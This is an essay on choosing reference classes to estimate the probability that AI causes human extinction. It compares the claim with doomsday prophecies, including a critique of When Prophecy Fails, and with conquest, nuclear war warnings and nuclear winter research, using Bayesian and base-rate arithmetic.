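Members of a good reference class share the causes of the outcome. People sort cases by visible features, which works when those features correlate with the hidden ones that determine the outcome. Manheim considers how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, then about 37, would live. Life expectancy for men in North Korea was 68. His father had lived to 70, his grandfather to 82 and his brother only to 46. These figures mostly reflect age and illness, but a dictator may also die in a coup, so other dictators are a better comparison. Applying this criterion requires a theory of what causes the outcome. Choosing a class therefore takes some inside view, and people who disagree about how AI could cause extinction will also disagree about the class.

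The second criterion is that nobody should use outcomes to decide which cases belong. "False alarms" clearly fails this criterion, since the class includes only warnings that turned out to be wrong. "Doomsday cults" may fail it less obviously, if people are quicker to call a group a cult after its prophecy has failed. A good check is to remove the outcomes from descriptions of past warnings and ask someone who doesn't know what happened which ones belong. This prevents bias in applying a membership rule but not in choosing the rule. Hanson's class of events that someone called unprecedented is defined without reference to outcomes, yet Yudkowsky could still complain that Hanson knew roughly what result it would give.

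A class also needs enough cases, because a short run of harmless outcomes rules out very little. Yudkowsky's class of new designers has only two members. Even if half of all new designers led to disaster, two in a row would be harmless a quarter of the time. But a large number of cases doesn't help if they are irrelevant. For example, records of punctual trains would not show that a new kind of aircraft is safe, however many there were.

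Finally, a reference class should have a description that people could have applied at the time. Manheim notes that, in hindsight, the right comparison for COVID-19 in March 2020 required a model of how control measures affect the spread of a disease. Emerging diseases of the previous decade were a poor guide, but that was hard to know in advance. Yudkowsky raises a related worry about scoring old predictions. Sceptics may count wild prophets as typical users of the inside view, although a careful person at the time would have dismissed them. Believers may pick out the one forecaster who happened to be right. The class "warnings that most relevant experts took seriously when they appeared" avoids both errors if researchers check what the experts wrote at the time instead of asking them now.

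### Narrow classes and broad ones

These criteria conflict, because requiring shared causes narrows a class and leaves fewer cases in it. A commenter on taw's post asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not and most large predators are. The obvious solution is to look at animals that are both, and philosophers have generally preferred the narrowest class with reliable figures. But repeated narrowing can leave no other cases to compare. Manheim narrows Kim's class to dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up Libya's nuclear programme, and Kim is the only member.

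*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes the same problem for an insurer estimating the chance that a customer called Alice will die within a year. The insurer could start with women of her age who have high blood pressure, then narrow the group by weight, job, marital status and vaccinations. Each added fact makes the group more like Alice but smaller. If each one halved the group, twenty facts would reduce a million customers to about one.

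With plenty of data, rival forecasters can settle much of their disagreement. Roth and colleagues take two models that often disagree and use the disagreements to find a large group of people for whom the models predict different average death rates. The actual rate can match at most one prediction, so the forecasters correct a model that got it wrong and repeat the process until the models agree about almost everyone. The models can still be wrong when they agree, and they may still disagree about a few individuals. Roth and colleagues suggest giving those cases to a panel of experts. Forecasters also disagree about human extinction from AI, but they have no large group of cases they could first use to correct their models.

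Statisticians handle a small class inside a larger one by *partial pooling*, which pulls the small class's rate towards that of the larger one. A simple version is:

estimate = (*n* × narrow rate + *k* × broad rate) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the narrow class, and *k* is the weight given to the broad rate, expressed as a number of cases. *k* should be larger the more similar the narrow classes within the broad one are.

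In tennis, for example, forecasters often use a player's own past percentage of points won on serve, but *Forecasting serve performance in professional tennis matches* warns that small samples bias these figures. Suppose that players win 64% of points on serve on average and *k* is 100. A newcomer who has won 16 of 20 points on serve has a rate of 80%, but the pooled estimate is 67%. A veteran who has won 1,600 of 2,000 has the same rate, but the pooled estimate is 79%. Ingram (2019), in *A point-based Bayesian hierarchical model to predict the outcome of tennis matches*, uses a more elaborate model of this kind, in which each player's estimate draws on the results of many players.

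The same formula can combine records of warnings. Suppose 2% of all catastrophe warnings came true, and one did in a narrow class of ten warnings from scientists about new technology. If *k* is 40, the pooled estimate is 3.6%, and if *k* is 5, it is 7.3%. A statistician with records for hundreds of tennis players can work out *k* from how much the players differ beyond what chance would produce. Warnings of catastrophe fall into only a handful of classes, so *k* would be largely a matter of judgment. Pooling also assumes that nobody has a reason, apart from the record, to expect the narrow class to differ from the rest. Someone who thinks scientific warnings are more reliable than prophecies has such a reason and shouldn't pool the two without allowing for it.

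### The AI claim in five classes

One can test a proposed class by identifying the feature that puts AI in it and checking whether that feature bears on the truth of the claim about AI. In a class of events, the feature matters if changing it would change the size of the danger. In a class of claims or claimants, it matters if it is more common among true claims than among false ones.

| Class | What it collects | Feature that puts AI in it | Does the feature bear on truth? |
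|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end | Claims | It foretells the end of the present world | No |
| Scientists who warned of nuclear war | Claimants | Some who give the warning have technical knowledge | Yes, if the knowledge covers the danger |
| Forecasts of environmental ruin | Claims | It extends a trend towards disaster | Only if nothing would check the trend |
| General-purpose technologies | Events | Companies build it and people use it for many tasks | Partly |
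| New kinds of designer | Events | It may design things, including better versions of itself | Yes |

Every extinction claim predicts human extinction, whether it is true or false, so that feature has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 among such claims and can't help anyone tell the true ones from the false. A forecaster's technical knowledge does bear on whether a claim is true, though knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to society. Good and bad forecasts both extend trends, but they differ in whether something, such as rising prices or a change of policy, would slow the trend before it did the damage.

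The remaining two classes concern the machines themselves, and they support opposite conclusions. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classed AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether it belongs there as the fundamental question about AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). It accepts that two centuries of harmless progress would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike any earlier technology, but denies that AI is. The reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be nearly right about jobs in 2035, but holds that AI could change what it means to be human more than any technology before it.

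The class of technologies has many members and a reassuring record, but none of those inventions could make its own plans. The class of new designers captures that ability, but it has only two members, and Yudkowsky chose them knowing how they had turned out. AI belongs with electricity to the extent that it does only what people use it for, and with the new designers to the extent that it can pursue goals and improve itself without people. Studying AI systems can show which description fits better, and the weight given to each class should depend on the findings.

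## Do doomsday cults set the right prior?

Doomsday cults are a fair comparison for a warning that people believe because of scripture, a vision or a leader whom nobody may contradict, but a poor one for a claim that outsiders can examine. How relevant they are to AI therefore depends on how much the warning rests on argument rather than on trust in the people who give it.

The record of doomsday cults is long but untidy. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of predicted dates for the end of the world. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, reports that the list has more than 200 entries, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and that the earliest come from the first century. A typical entry records a well-known person who announced the end in public, usually in writing.

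This way of collecting cases leaves out obscure prophets and counts persistent ones several times. Conway Hall, a London venue for humanist talks, attributes five dates to the Jehovah's Witnesses and their founder: 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. The list also omits warnings that give no date, which would exclude most warnings about AI.

### When the saucers did not come

Critics of AI warnings often add that believers in doom keep believing whatever happens. The usual source for this claim is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand as she wrote. Based on what she wrote, she predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers the day before. The researchers and their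 paid observers posed as believers and waited with the group.

No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had turned most reporters away now contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief and have fellow believers around them may respond to its failure by recruiting harder. The case helped launch the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. The psychologists suggested that the same process might explain the rise of Christianity.

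*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers and reports instead that the group had been recruiting for months before the date. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine in September 1954. Martin said her aliens had told her to spread the word, and the psychologists had watched members press five teenage boys to accept that they were among the saved. Kelly also notes that the psychologists interpreted two similar visits to Martin's house differently. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots listened to her teachings for over an hour, and the psychologists treated his visit as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, an Air Force sergeant listened for an hour and a half, and the psychologists used his visit as an example of how hard the group recruited.

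The researchers also helped produce what they observed. Martin had come to regard Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead answered that he had cut every tie and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken had gone back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer had joined the group by inventing a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the membership.

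The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found nobody in charge and no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a saucer magazine that she had not really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. She later taught under another name, and the twenty-four volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defense of the prophecy.

Kelly's evidence that the researchers steered events is strong, because much of it comes from their own notes. His claim that belief died is weaker, because he counts belief as surviving only if people kept believing in this particular flood and its cancellation. Martin and the Laugheads continued to study alien messages. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed, and that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than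 Kelly supposes. Martin's remark to the magazine also looks as much like a reinterpretation of the prophecy as an admission that it was wrong. Laughead also reinterpreted it, suggesting that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted.

### How many groups outlive a failed date

One small group with so many researchers in it could never have shown what believers usually do. Dawson (1999) reviewed thirteen groups and listed twelve as having survived a failed prophecy. But he listed three of the twelve, including Martin's, as surviving only "for a time", and a fourth as "barely" surviving. He wrote that a fifth, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics in Canada, had survived "quite well", but Kelly found that Dawson's own source described it as already defunct. Without those five, seven of the thirteen groups count as survivors. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of new religions who wrote in 1985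 that prophecy seldom fails within religious groups, gave five examples of survival. Kelly reports that two of them broke up at once, a third lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified.

In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that most groups die after a failed prophecy, and that the published cases make survival look more common than it is. Scholars can easily find a group that still exists, while one that dissolved within a week may leave no trace. Suppose 100 groups each name a date and 70 collapse when it passes. If scholars find half of the survivors but only a tenth of the groups that collapsed, they will study 15 survivors and 7 collapsed groups, and conclude that 68% of groups survive when only 30% do.

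Some groups do last. On 29 April 1980, members of a small Baha'i sect entered fallout shelters, expecting a nuclear war to kill a third of the world's population within an hour. The sect lost members and enthusiasm when the war did not come, but *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows it through many years of further predictions. The Jehovah's Witnesses have lasted much longer. *How Prophecy Succeeds* attributes their changes of date more to new readings of biblical chronology than to failed predictions. Kelly thinks groups fare better when their prophecies rest on a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rest on a leader's private revelations.

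These findings weaken the charge that people who warn about AI would keep their beliefs after any failed prediction, because its best-known example is a group that quickly dissolved, but they don't refute it. Published argument is also a widely accepted source of authority, so if Kelly is right, a movement built on it might well survive a missed date. Martin's circle shows how people can drop a prediction and keep the outlook that produced it. For people worried about AI, that would be reasonable if the date were only a rough estimate of when a danger might arrive, but not if their argument required the disaster to have happened by then.

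In either case, the believers' stubbornness is no evidence about the danger, and everyone else should examine their reasons instead.

### The AI messiah

*The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022) compares the claims themselves rather than the behaviour of believers. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, they will have heaven on earth, and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. If not, everyone will die or suffer something worse. Briggs says most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have this form. He gives such claims almost no weight because humanity has heard many and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts within the community making the claim would hardly change his view, since people who trusted insiders in earlier cases were misled.

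Thelot finds that doomsday prophecies and AI warnings share a plot with six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, frail bodies and limited minds replace sin, mass unemployment is among the trials, and the researcher who makes AI safe is the redeemer. Thelot concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

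The plot fits partly because Thelot combines the views of people who disagree. The promise of escape from the body comes from enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and the expectation of extinction comes from pessimists such as Yudkowsky. The plot is also loose enough to fit a true warning. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. A true announcement that a large asteroid was on course for the Earth would also contain the prophecy, the peril and the hope of rescue.

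Some people who liken AI warnings to doomsday prophecy use the likeness to argue that warnings about climate change deserve more trust. They say that climate scientists project from causes already at work and have seen earlier projections confirmed, whereas stories about AI involve a sudden break in history, followed by virtual heavens and new bodies. But confirmed projections would be a good reason to trust climate scientists even if their warnings read like the Book of Revelation. Some environmental warnings do read much like it. In them, human greed brings ruin, and those who change their ways can live in harmony. The scholars Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky compared parts of the environmental movement with religious sects. Climate warnings may deserve more trust than AI warnings, but the reason is the track record of climate scientists, and the likeness to prophecy adds little.

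### How much the form of a story is worth

The messianic form counts against the AI claim only if false warnings take that form more often than true ones. Nobody has measured this on a fair sample of past warnings.

Even without a measurement, arithmetic limits what the form could prove. Take Freitas-Groff's average of 3.94% for threatening inventions as the prior:

| False warnings with this form | True warnings with this form | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
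|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 3.94% |
| 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.45% |

Lowering the same prior to 0.01%, roughly what "almost no weight" might mean, would require false warnings to take this form about 410 times as often as true ones. Even if every false warning took this form, fewer than one in 400 true warnings could.

True warnings about superhuman AI are unlikely to avoid the form so completely. A machine that outdid people at most intellectual work would have powers that earlier generations attributed only to gods. It might cure diseases or seize control, so an accurate description would include both great promise and great danger. The ratio may still be below 1, because stories that resemble familiar ones probably spread more easily, which would help false claims of this form reach the public. A ratio between 0.5 and 1 seems more plausible than 1 in 410,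 though this is only a judgment. Anyone who took the prior from the class of messianic prophecies has already counted the resemblance, so applying the ratio as well would count it twice.

### Argument instead of revelation

Briggs's imaginary prophet offers no evidence. In one reply, the prophet can instead show that prayers to the approaching god already work, work better every year, and have earned companies billions. People should take that prophet seriously, and AI systems do exist, improve and earn money. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that powerful AI is coming, but it does not show that powerful AI would kill everyone.

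Another reply is that a speaker's bias matters mainly to listeners who have to rely on the speaker's word. If an optimist says the weather is lovely, someone in a windowless room should discount the remark, but someone outside can see the weather and ignore the speaker's optimism. Likewise, people who can assess the argument about AI themselves have little need to consider the history of doomsday prophets.

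Many people cannot assess it, or have not tried. Briggs published his essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One participant there reported that members, when asked why they thought AI was so dangerous, often answered first that a lot of smart people were worried. How well similar communities have reasoned in the past matters for anyone who defers in this way.

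Even those who follow the argument have reason to be cautious. Most people have at some time heard a persuasive case for a false conclusion and failed to find the flaw, so finding an argument convincing is weak evidence that it is sound. An AI safety researcher who answered Briggs accepted this, but thought the community's habits of criticism made it better at finding the truth than most groups that expect the end of the world. The researcher may be right, but members of a mistaken group would probably believe the same of themselves, so outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on the group's own opinion, such as a record of scored forecasts.

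### Conquest as a rival comparison

Other critics of Briggs dispute his choice of reference class. An Aztec ruler who heard in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant ships could have reasoned that priests were always predicting disaster and had always been wrong. Within a few years the invaders had destroyed his state. Small forces with better technology have overwhelmed much larger societies in several parts of the world. An advanced AI would also start out vastly outnumbered and might have a similar technological advantage.

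Early in the nineteenth century, Māori tribes in New Zealand began to buy muskets from European merchants. In 1818 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika used them in devastating raids on people who still fought with wood and stone, and other tribes armed themselves in response. Between 1807 and 1837, Māori fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids. Some tribes gained, but Māori as a whole lost heavily. People fear that a race to build AI could similarly reward the leader while harming everyone.

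Conquest has serious faults as a reference class. Those who propose it chose examples whose outcomes they knew, and a proper count would include landings that local people repelled and first meetings that led to trade. The invaders were also humans who wanted land, labour and wealth, whereas the central dispute about AI is what, if anything, it would want. Many conquered societies lost their independence and a large part of their population, but their people often survived, so the comparison supports a higher prior for loss of control or mass death than for extinction. Its main use against Briggs is to show that an equally natural description of the same claim gives a much less reassuring record.

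### Christian stories about a real danger

The likeness may also be real and come from culture. Christianity is by far the most influential religion with a story about a saviour who will return and transform the world, and many other religions have nothing so dramatic. People who grew up with that story may use it to describe any great change, real or imaginary. Briggs later moved towards this view. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, but he accepted that their shape might come from the culture of the people making them, and that this was no reason for complacency about AI.

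If he is right, people should distrust the parts of the warning that the old story would have supplied anyway: a single godlike machine, a sudden arrival and a small band of saviours. A slower, duller danger would remain, in which many AI systems take over economic work until people no longer matter to it. Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have described futures closer to this one. These accounts may get too little attention because they make worse stories.

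The AI warning also differs from the Christian story in ways that affect what people should do. In Revelation, the end fulfils God's plan, and believers know what God wants. In the AI warning, people build the powerful being, may not understand its aims, and could decide not to build it.

### Signs that a group cannot correct its mistakes

Briggs observed that many effective altruists pledge part of their income, follow special diets, attend large gatherings and study the writings of a recognised elite. These habits resemble religion, but they are weak evidence about whether the group's beliefs are true. Environmentalists and political parties hold gatherings too. A group's habits are relevant to whether its beliefs are true when they prevent members from discovering that they are wrong.

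Closed membership makes a group's agreement weaker evidence for its belief, because people who meet only fellow believers rarely hear good objections. If a hundred followers must agree with a leader, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion. Penalties for doubt are worse still, because when doubters have to keep quiet or leave, the remaining members will be unanimous whether the belief is true or false. Their unanimity then has a likelihood ratio of 1. A leader who moves the predicted date without explanation also prevents anyone from learning which assumption failed. An honest forecaster would identify the assumption and say what else in the forecast depends on it.

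Martin's group had only some of these faults. It welcomed strangers, and several followers drifted away as the deadlines passed. But its members mistook invented dreams and planted observers for independent support. A community can make a milder version of that mistake without any deception if its members have all read the same few authors but treat their agreement as independent evidence.

The effective altruism movement is more open than a cult. Briggs's criticism appeared on the movement's own forum, and many members thanked him for it. Some shared his unease. One asked why people were wearing shirts with the philosopher William MacAskill's face on them. Another thought that the first people to worry about AI had mostly weighed the arguments, but that later recruits might join because of money, authority or a wish to fit in. The more people join for those reasons, the less each additional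 believer adds to the evidence for AI risk.

The Zizians were a small group that broke away from the San Francisco Bay Area rationalists, a movement devoted to clear reasoning, many of whose members fear AI. American authorities have linked people associated with the group to several killings between 2022 and 2025. Critics see a connection with the movement's beliefs, arguing that someone who thinks the fate of the world is at stake can excuse almost anything. Members point out that the group had turned against the movement's main organisations, and that rationalists had publicly warned about it before the 2025 killings.

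Both sides may be right about how the group arose, but its violence is almost no evidence about whether AI will cause human extinction, because a real danger could drive a few people to extremes as easily as an imaginary one. The case is better evidence about the risk of isolated groups forming around such a belief. It is also a good reason to give little weight to the testimony of any group that cuts its members off from people who disagree.

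## Do nuclear warnings set the right prior?

Warnings about nuclear war are a closer match for the AI extinction claim than religious prophecies are, because many came from people who understood the technology, including some who had built it. But the nuclear warnings are harder to score. A dated prophecy fails when its date passes, whereas most nuclear warnings named no date and could still come true, since nine countries have the weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That may be because the danger was always small, because people were lucky, or because they heeded the warnings and prevented a war.

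### From the bomber to the bomb

A generation before the atomic bomb, people gave similar warnings about aircraft. The World Socialist Movement reprints two from 1924. A Mr Barnes predicted that air war would inevitably bring revolution and that civilisation would collapse before either side had won. Commander Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, was convinced that another such war would drive the peoples of Europe to overthrow the existing order.

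Baldwin (1932) forecast in *A Fear for the Future* that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, often through cloud. He said that no expert in Europe believed this could be done. Baldwin had chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence for five years and was as well informed as a politician could be. He was certain of the outcome, but he gave no year for the war and did not expect it "just yet". In the same debate, Attlee made his forecast conditional on governments failing to restrain air warfare (Hansard, 1932).

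Winston Churchill was more cautious. He said air power might end either war or civilisation, according to a March 1933 press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. He complained that Baldwin's speech had caused alarm without offering guidance, and called for stronger air defences.

The technical part of Baldwin's warning was soon out of date. Hansard's *Air Defence* records that in 1936 a member asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether better defences had falsified it, and he would say only that there had been valuable progress. The year before, British engineers had begun developing radar, which let fighters find bombers without searching the whole sky. Fear of the bomber had helped to pay for it, so the warning was partly self-defeating. But Germany and Japan suffered much heavier bombing than Britain, and civilisation survived there too, so the forecast would have failed even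 without radar. Attlee's forecast failed just as clearly, because no agreement restrained the bombing and the disaster still did not follow.

After 1945 the warnings came from scientists. The Spectator recalled in 1954 that the atomic scientists had known better than anyone that other countries would soon have the bomb. This was an intermediate prediction, a checkable claim about what people will see before the catastrophe if the warning is right. It came true when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. *Scorpions in a Bottle* (Engineering and Science, 1961) reported that those who took dark views in 1945 had been right. They had been right about the arms race, but there had been no nuclear war. Some scientists campaigned to stop the arms race, including the chemist Linus Pauling, who spent years organising petitions among the world's scientists. *Out of the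 Nuclear Shadow* (2015) quotes his view that scientists have a special responsibility because nuclear war is so much a matter of science.

The best-known warning from this period is the Doomsday Clock. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the American bomb project, printed a clock on its cover showing seven minutes to midnight. The *Bulletin* has since moved the hands many times, including to two minutes in 1953, seventeen in 1991 and 89 seconds in 2025. The clock gives no date, and nobody has said what chance of war a minute stands for, so no event short of catastrophe could prove it wrong. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began and ended between two settings. Recent settings reflect climate change and other dangers as well as fear of nuclear war.

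The boldest forecast came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former scientist who had spent twenty years as an official. In his 1960 lecture *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, he argued that if enough states held enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness, and he set a deadline: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty only if states reached no agreement on nuclear tests, the arms race accelerated and other countries joined it. People who quote the sentence as a failed prophecy usually leave out these conditions.

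The conditions were only partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones, but the arms race continued, and China tested a bomb in 1964. By the end of 1970 no bomb had produced a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. The closest events were the crashes of American bombers in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, which set off the conventional explosives in some of their bombs and scattered plutonium.

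The treaty partly excuses Snow, but his reasoning was weak anyway. A risk run every year will eventually produce a disaster, but that doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. At 1% a year, the chance of a disaster reaches one half only after 69 years. To be even 90% sure of one within ten years, Snow would have had to assume an annual risk of about 21%.

| Warning | Date given | Likelihood given | Outcome |
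|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, 1924 | None | Certain if air war came | Revolution and collapse |
| Baldwin, 1932 | The next war, but no year | Certain | End of European civilisation |
| Attlee, 1932 | None | Certain unless air war was restrained | End of civilisation |
| Churchill, 1933 | None | Possible | End of war or of civilisation |
| Atomic scientists, after 1945 | Before long | Treated as known | Other countries get the bomb |
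| Doomsday Clock, from 1947 | None | None | Global catastrophe |
| Snow, 1960 | Within ten years | Certain on stated conditions | Some bombs explode |

None of these warnings gave a numerical probability, and only Snow's gave a deadline in years. None claimed that everyone would die, so they are better evidence of the accuracy of informed people's forecasts of war and collapse than of extinction claims.

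### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

Suppose each of the 81 years since 1945 carried the same unknown risk of nuclear war. The earlier formulas for a record with no successes give an annual risk of 1/83, or 1.2%, from a uniform prior, and 0.5/82, or 0.6%, from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. The risk over the next ten years is then about 11% or 6%, respectively.

These estimates may seem high after so long without a war. But the record fits a wide range of risks:

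| True annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 44% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 19% | 18% |
| 3% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 40% |

If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1%, someone who lives to 80 would have a 55% chance of seeing one, which most people would call alarming. Yet the chance of going 81 years without one would still be almost 50%. The usual statistical standard rejects a value if it would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the record rules out only annual risks above about 3.6%. That excludes the risk that Snow's deadline required, but the record is still consistent with nuclear war having been a serious danger throughout.

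Assuming equal risk every year is crude. If war is likely only during grave crises, and there have been ten, the quiet years between them provide very little evidence about the risk. The uniform prior then gives an 8.3% risk of war in the next crisis, and the annual risk depends on how often crises occur.

Published estimates vary with what the experts were asked. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar surveyed about eighty security specialists on the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20% and the average was 29%, well above the 6% to 11% estimated from the record, though the question also covered terrorist attacks. No attack occurred, but that was the most likely result even if the true chance was 20%.

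In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median nuclear expert said 8%, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a proven record on short-range questions, said 4%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% and 0.5% per decade. These figures can be much lower than the estimates from the record without contradicting them, because a war in which only one or two bombs exploded would count toward those estimates but not toward the tournament's question.

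### False alarm, luck or prevention

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the warnings were false alarms. If the risk had been negligible, say 0.01% a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would have been 99%. At 1% a year, it would have been 44%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.2, so someone who thought the two risk levels equally likely would move to a 69% belief that the risk was negligible. Other evidence would cancel this out if it were just over twice as probable under the 1% risk as under the negligible one.

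The documented near misses are probably stronger evidence than that. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 9 November 1979, a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was an error and reported it as one. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

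How close these incidents came to war is disputed. The story of B-59 relies on recollections that emerged decades later, and in 1979 American officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. The same incident can be counted as a narrow escape or as a safeguard that worked. If there had been ten near misses, each with an independent 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been about 35%. The average risk would have been about 1.3% a year, close to the estimate from the uniform prior. If each had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of avoiding it every time would have been about one in a thousand. Near misses are therefore good evidence of danger, but the absence of war is evidence against the most frightening accounts of them.

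It is harder to show that warnings prevented a war. Governments signed the test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, but the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,000, with the deepest cuts coming as the Cold War ended and the superpowers had less to fight about. Arms control shows that governments took the danger seriously, but war might have been avoided even without it.

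Some leaders said that warnings had moved them. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that a television film about nuclear war had left him deeply depressed, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said that scientists' models of its effects on the climate had spurred him to act. Such testimony supports the idea that the warnings helped prevent the war they described, although politicians like to explain their decisions in ways that do them credit. Deterrence is a simpler explanation, since leaders who expected the other side to retaliate had reason to avoid war even without the warnings. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, gave luck much of the credit for avoiding nuclear war.

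Warnings can also make a danger worse. Baldwin thought fear of bombing might deter nations from war but was much more likely to make them arm. Snow recalled that he and his colleagues supported building the atomic bomb because, until 1944, they thought Germany might build one. Germany was nowhere near building one, but the fear that it might helped produce the atomic bomb.

The near misses suggest that the danger of nuclear war was probably real, but nobody knows how much luck, deterrence or the people who gave warnings helped to prevent it. A sceptic about AI therefore can't fairly count nuclear war as a failed prediction. The interwar forecasts do count as failures, because the war they described took place and civilisation survived it.

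### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war would not necessarily threaten everyone, so a claim that it could cause extinction needs a mechanism that would harm people far from any target. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and other scientists proposed such a mechanism, in which burning cities would send up enormous amounts of soot. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and it would stay there for years, dimming the sun and ruining harvests. The scientists predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). A series of large studies later forecast less extreme cold, but supported the conclusion that a war between the superpowers would cool the whole planet.

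The proposal is a useful test because researchers can check parts of it without a war. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming across Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it didn't harm Asian harvests. Palladium counts this against the models. It is stronger evidence against the forecasters' judgment, because they had applied the theory to a different kind of fire. Fires at hundreds of separate desert wells don't merge into a single firestorm, as fires in a city may.

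Palladium also cites the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but cleared much faster than the models had predicted. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites a satellite study of the same fires which found that the soot had lifted itself, as the theory requires. A 2019 paper in *Science* by Pengfei Yu and colleagues supports both claims. It reported that the sun's heat raised the plume from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, but that the smoke lasted 40% less time than a standard model predicted, because the model left out chemical reactions that destroy organic matter. The fires thus confirmed the step that had failed in Kuwait and weakened the claim about how long the smoke would last. The paper estimated that only about 2% of the smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs most sunlight, and smoke from a burning city could be a very different mixture.

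That mixture is one of the main unknowns in the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress commissioned. The committee reviewed existing research, did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It divided the question into steps, from the weapons used to the fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and found that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist. Some had also assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, but the committee thought they were more likely to fire about half. Its largest scenario for future studies has 2,000 warheads.

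According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about how much would get there. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, the Academies advised researchers to spend less effort on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

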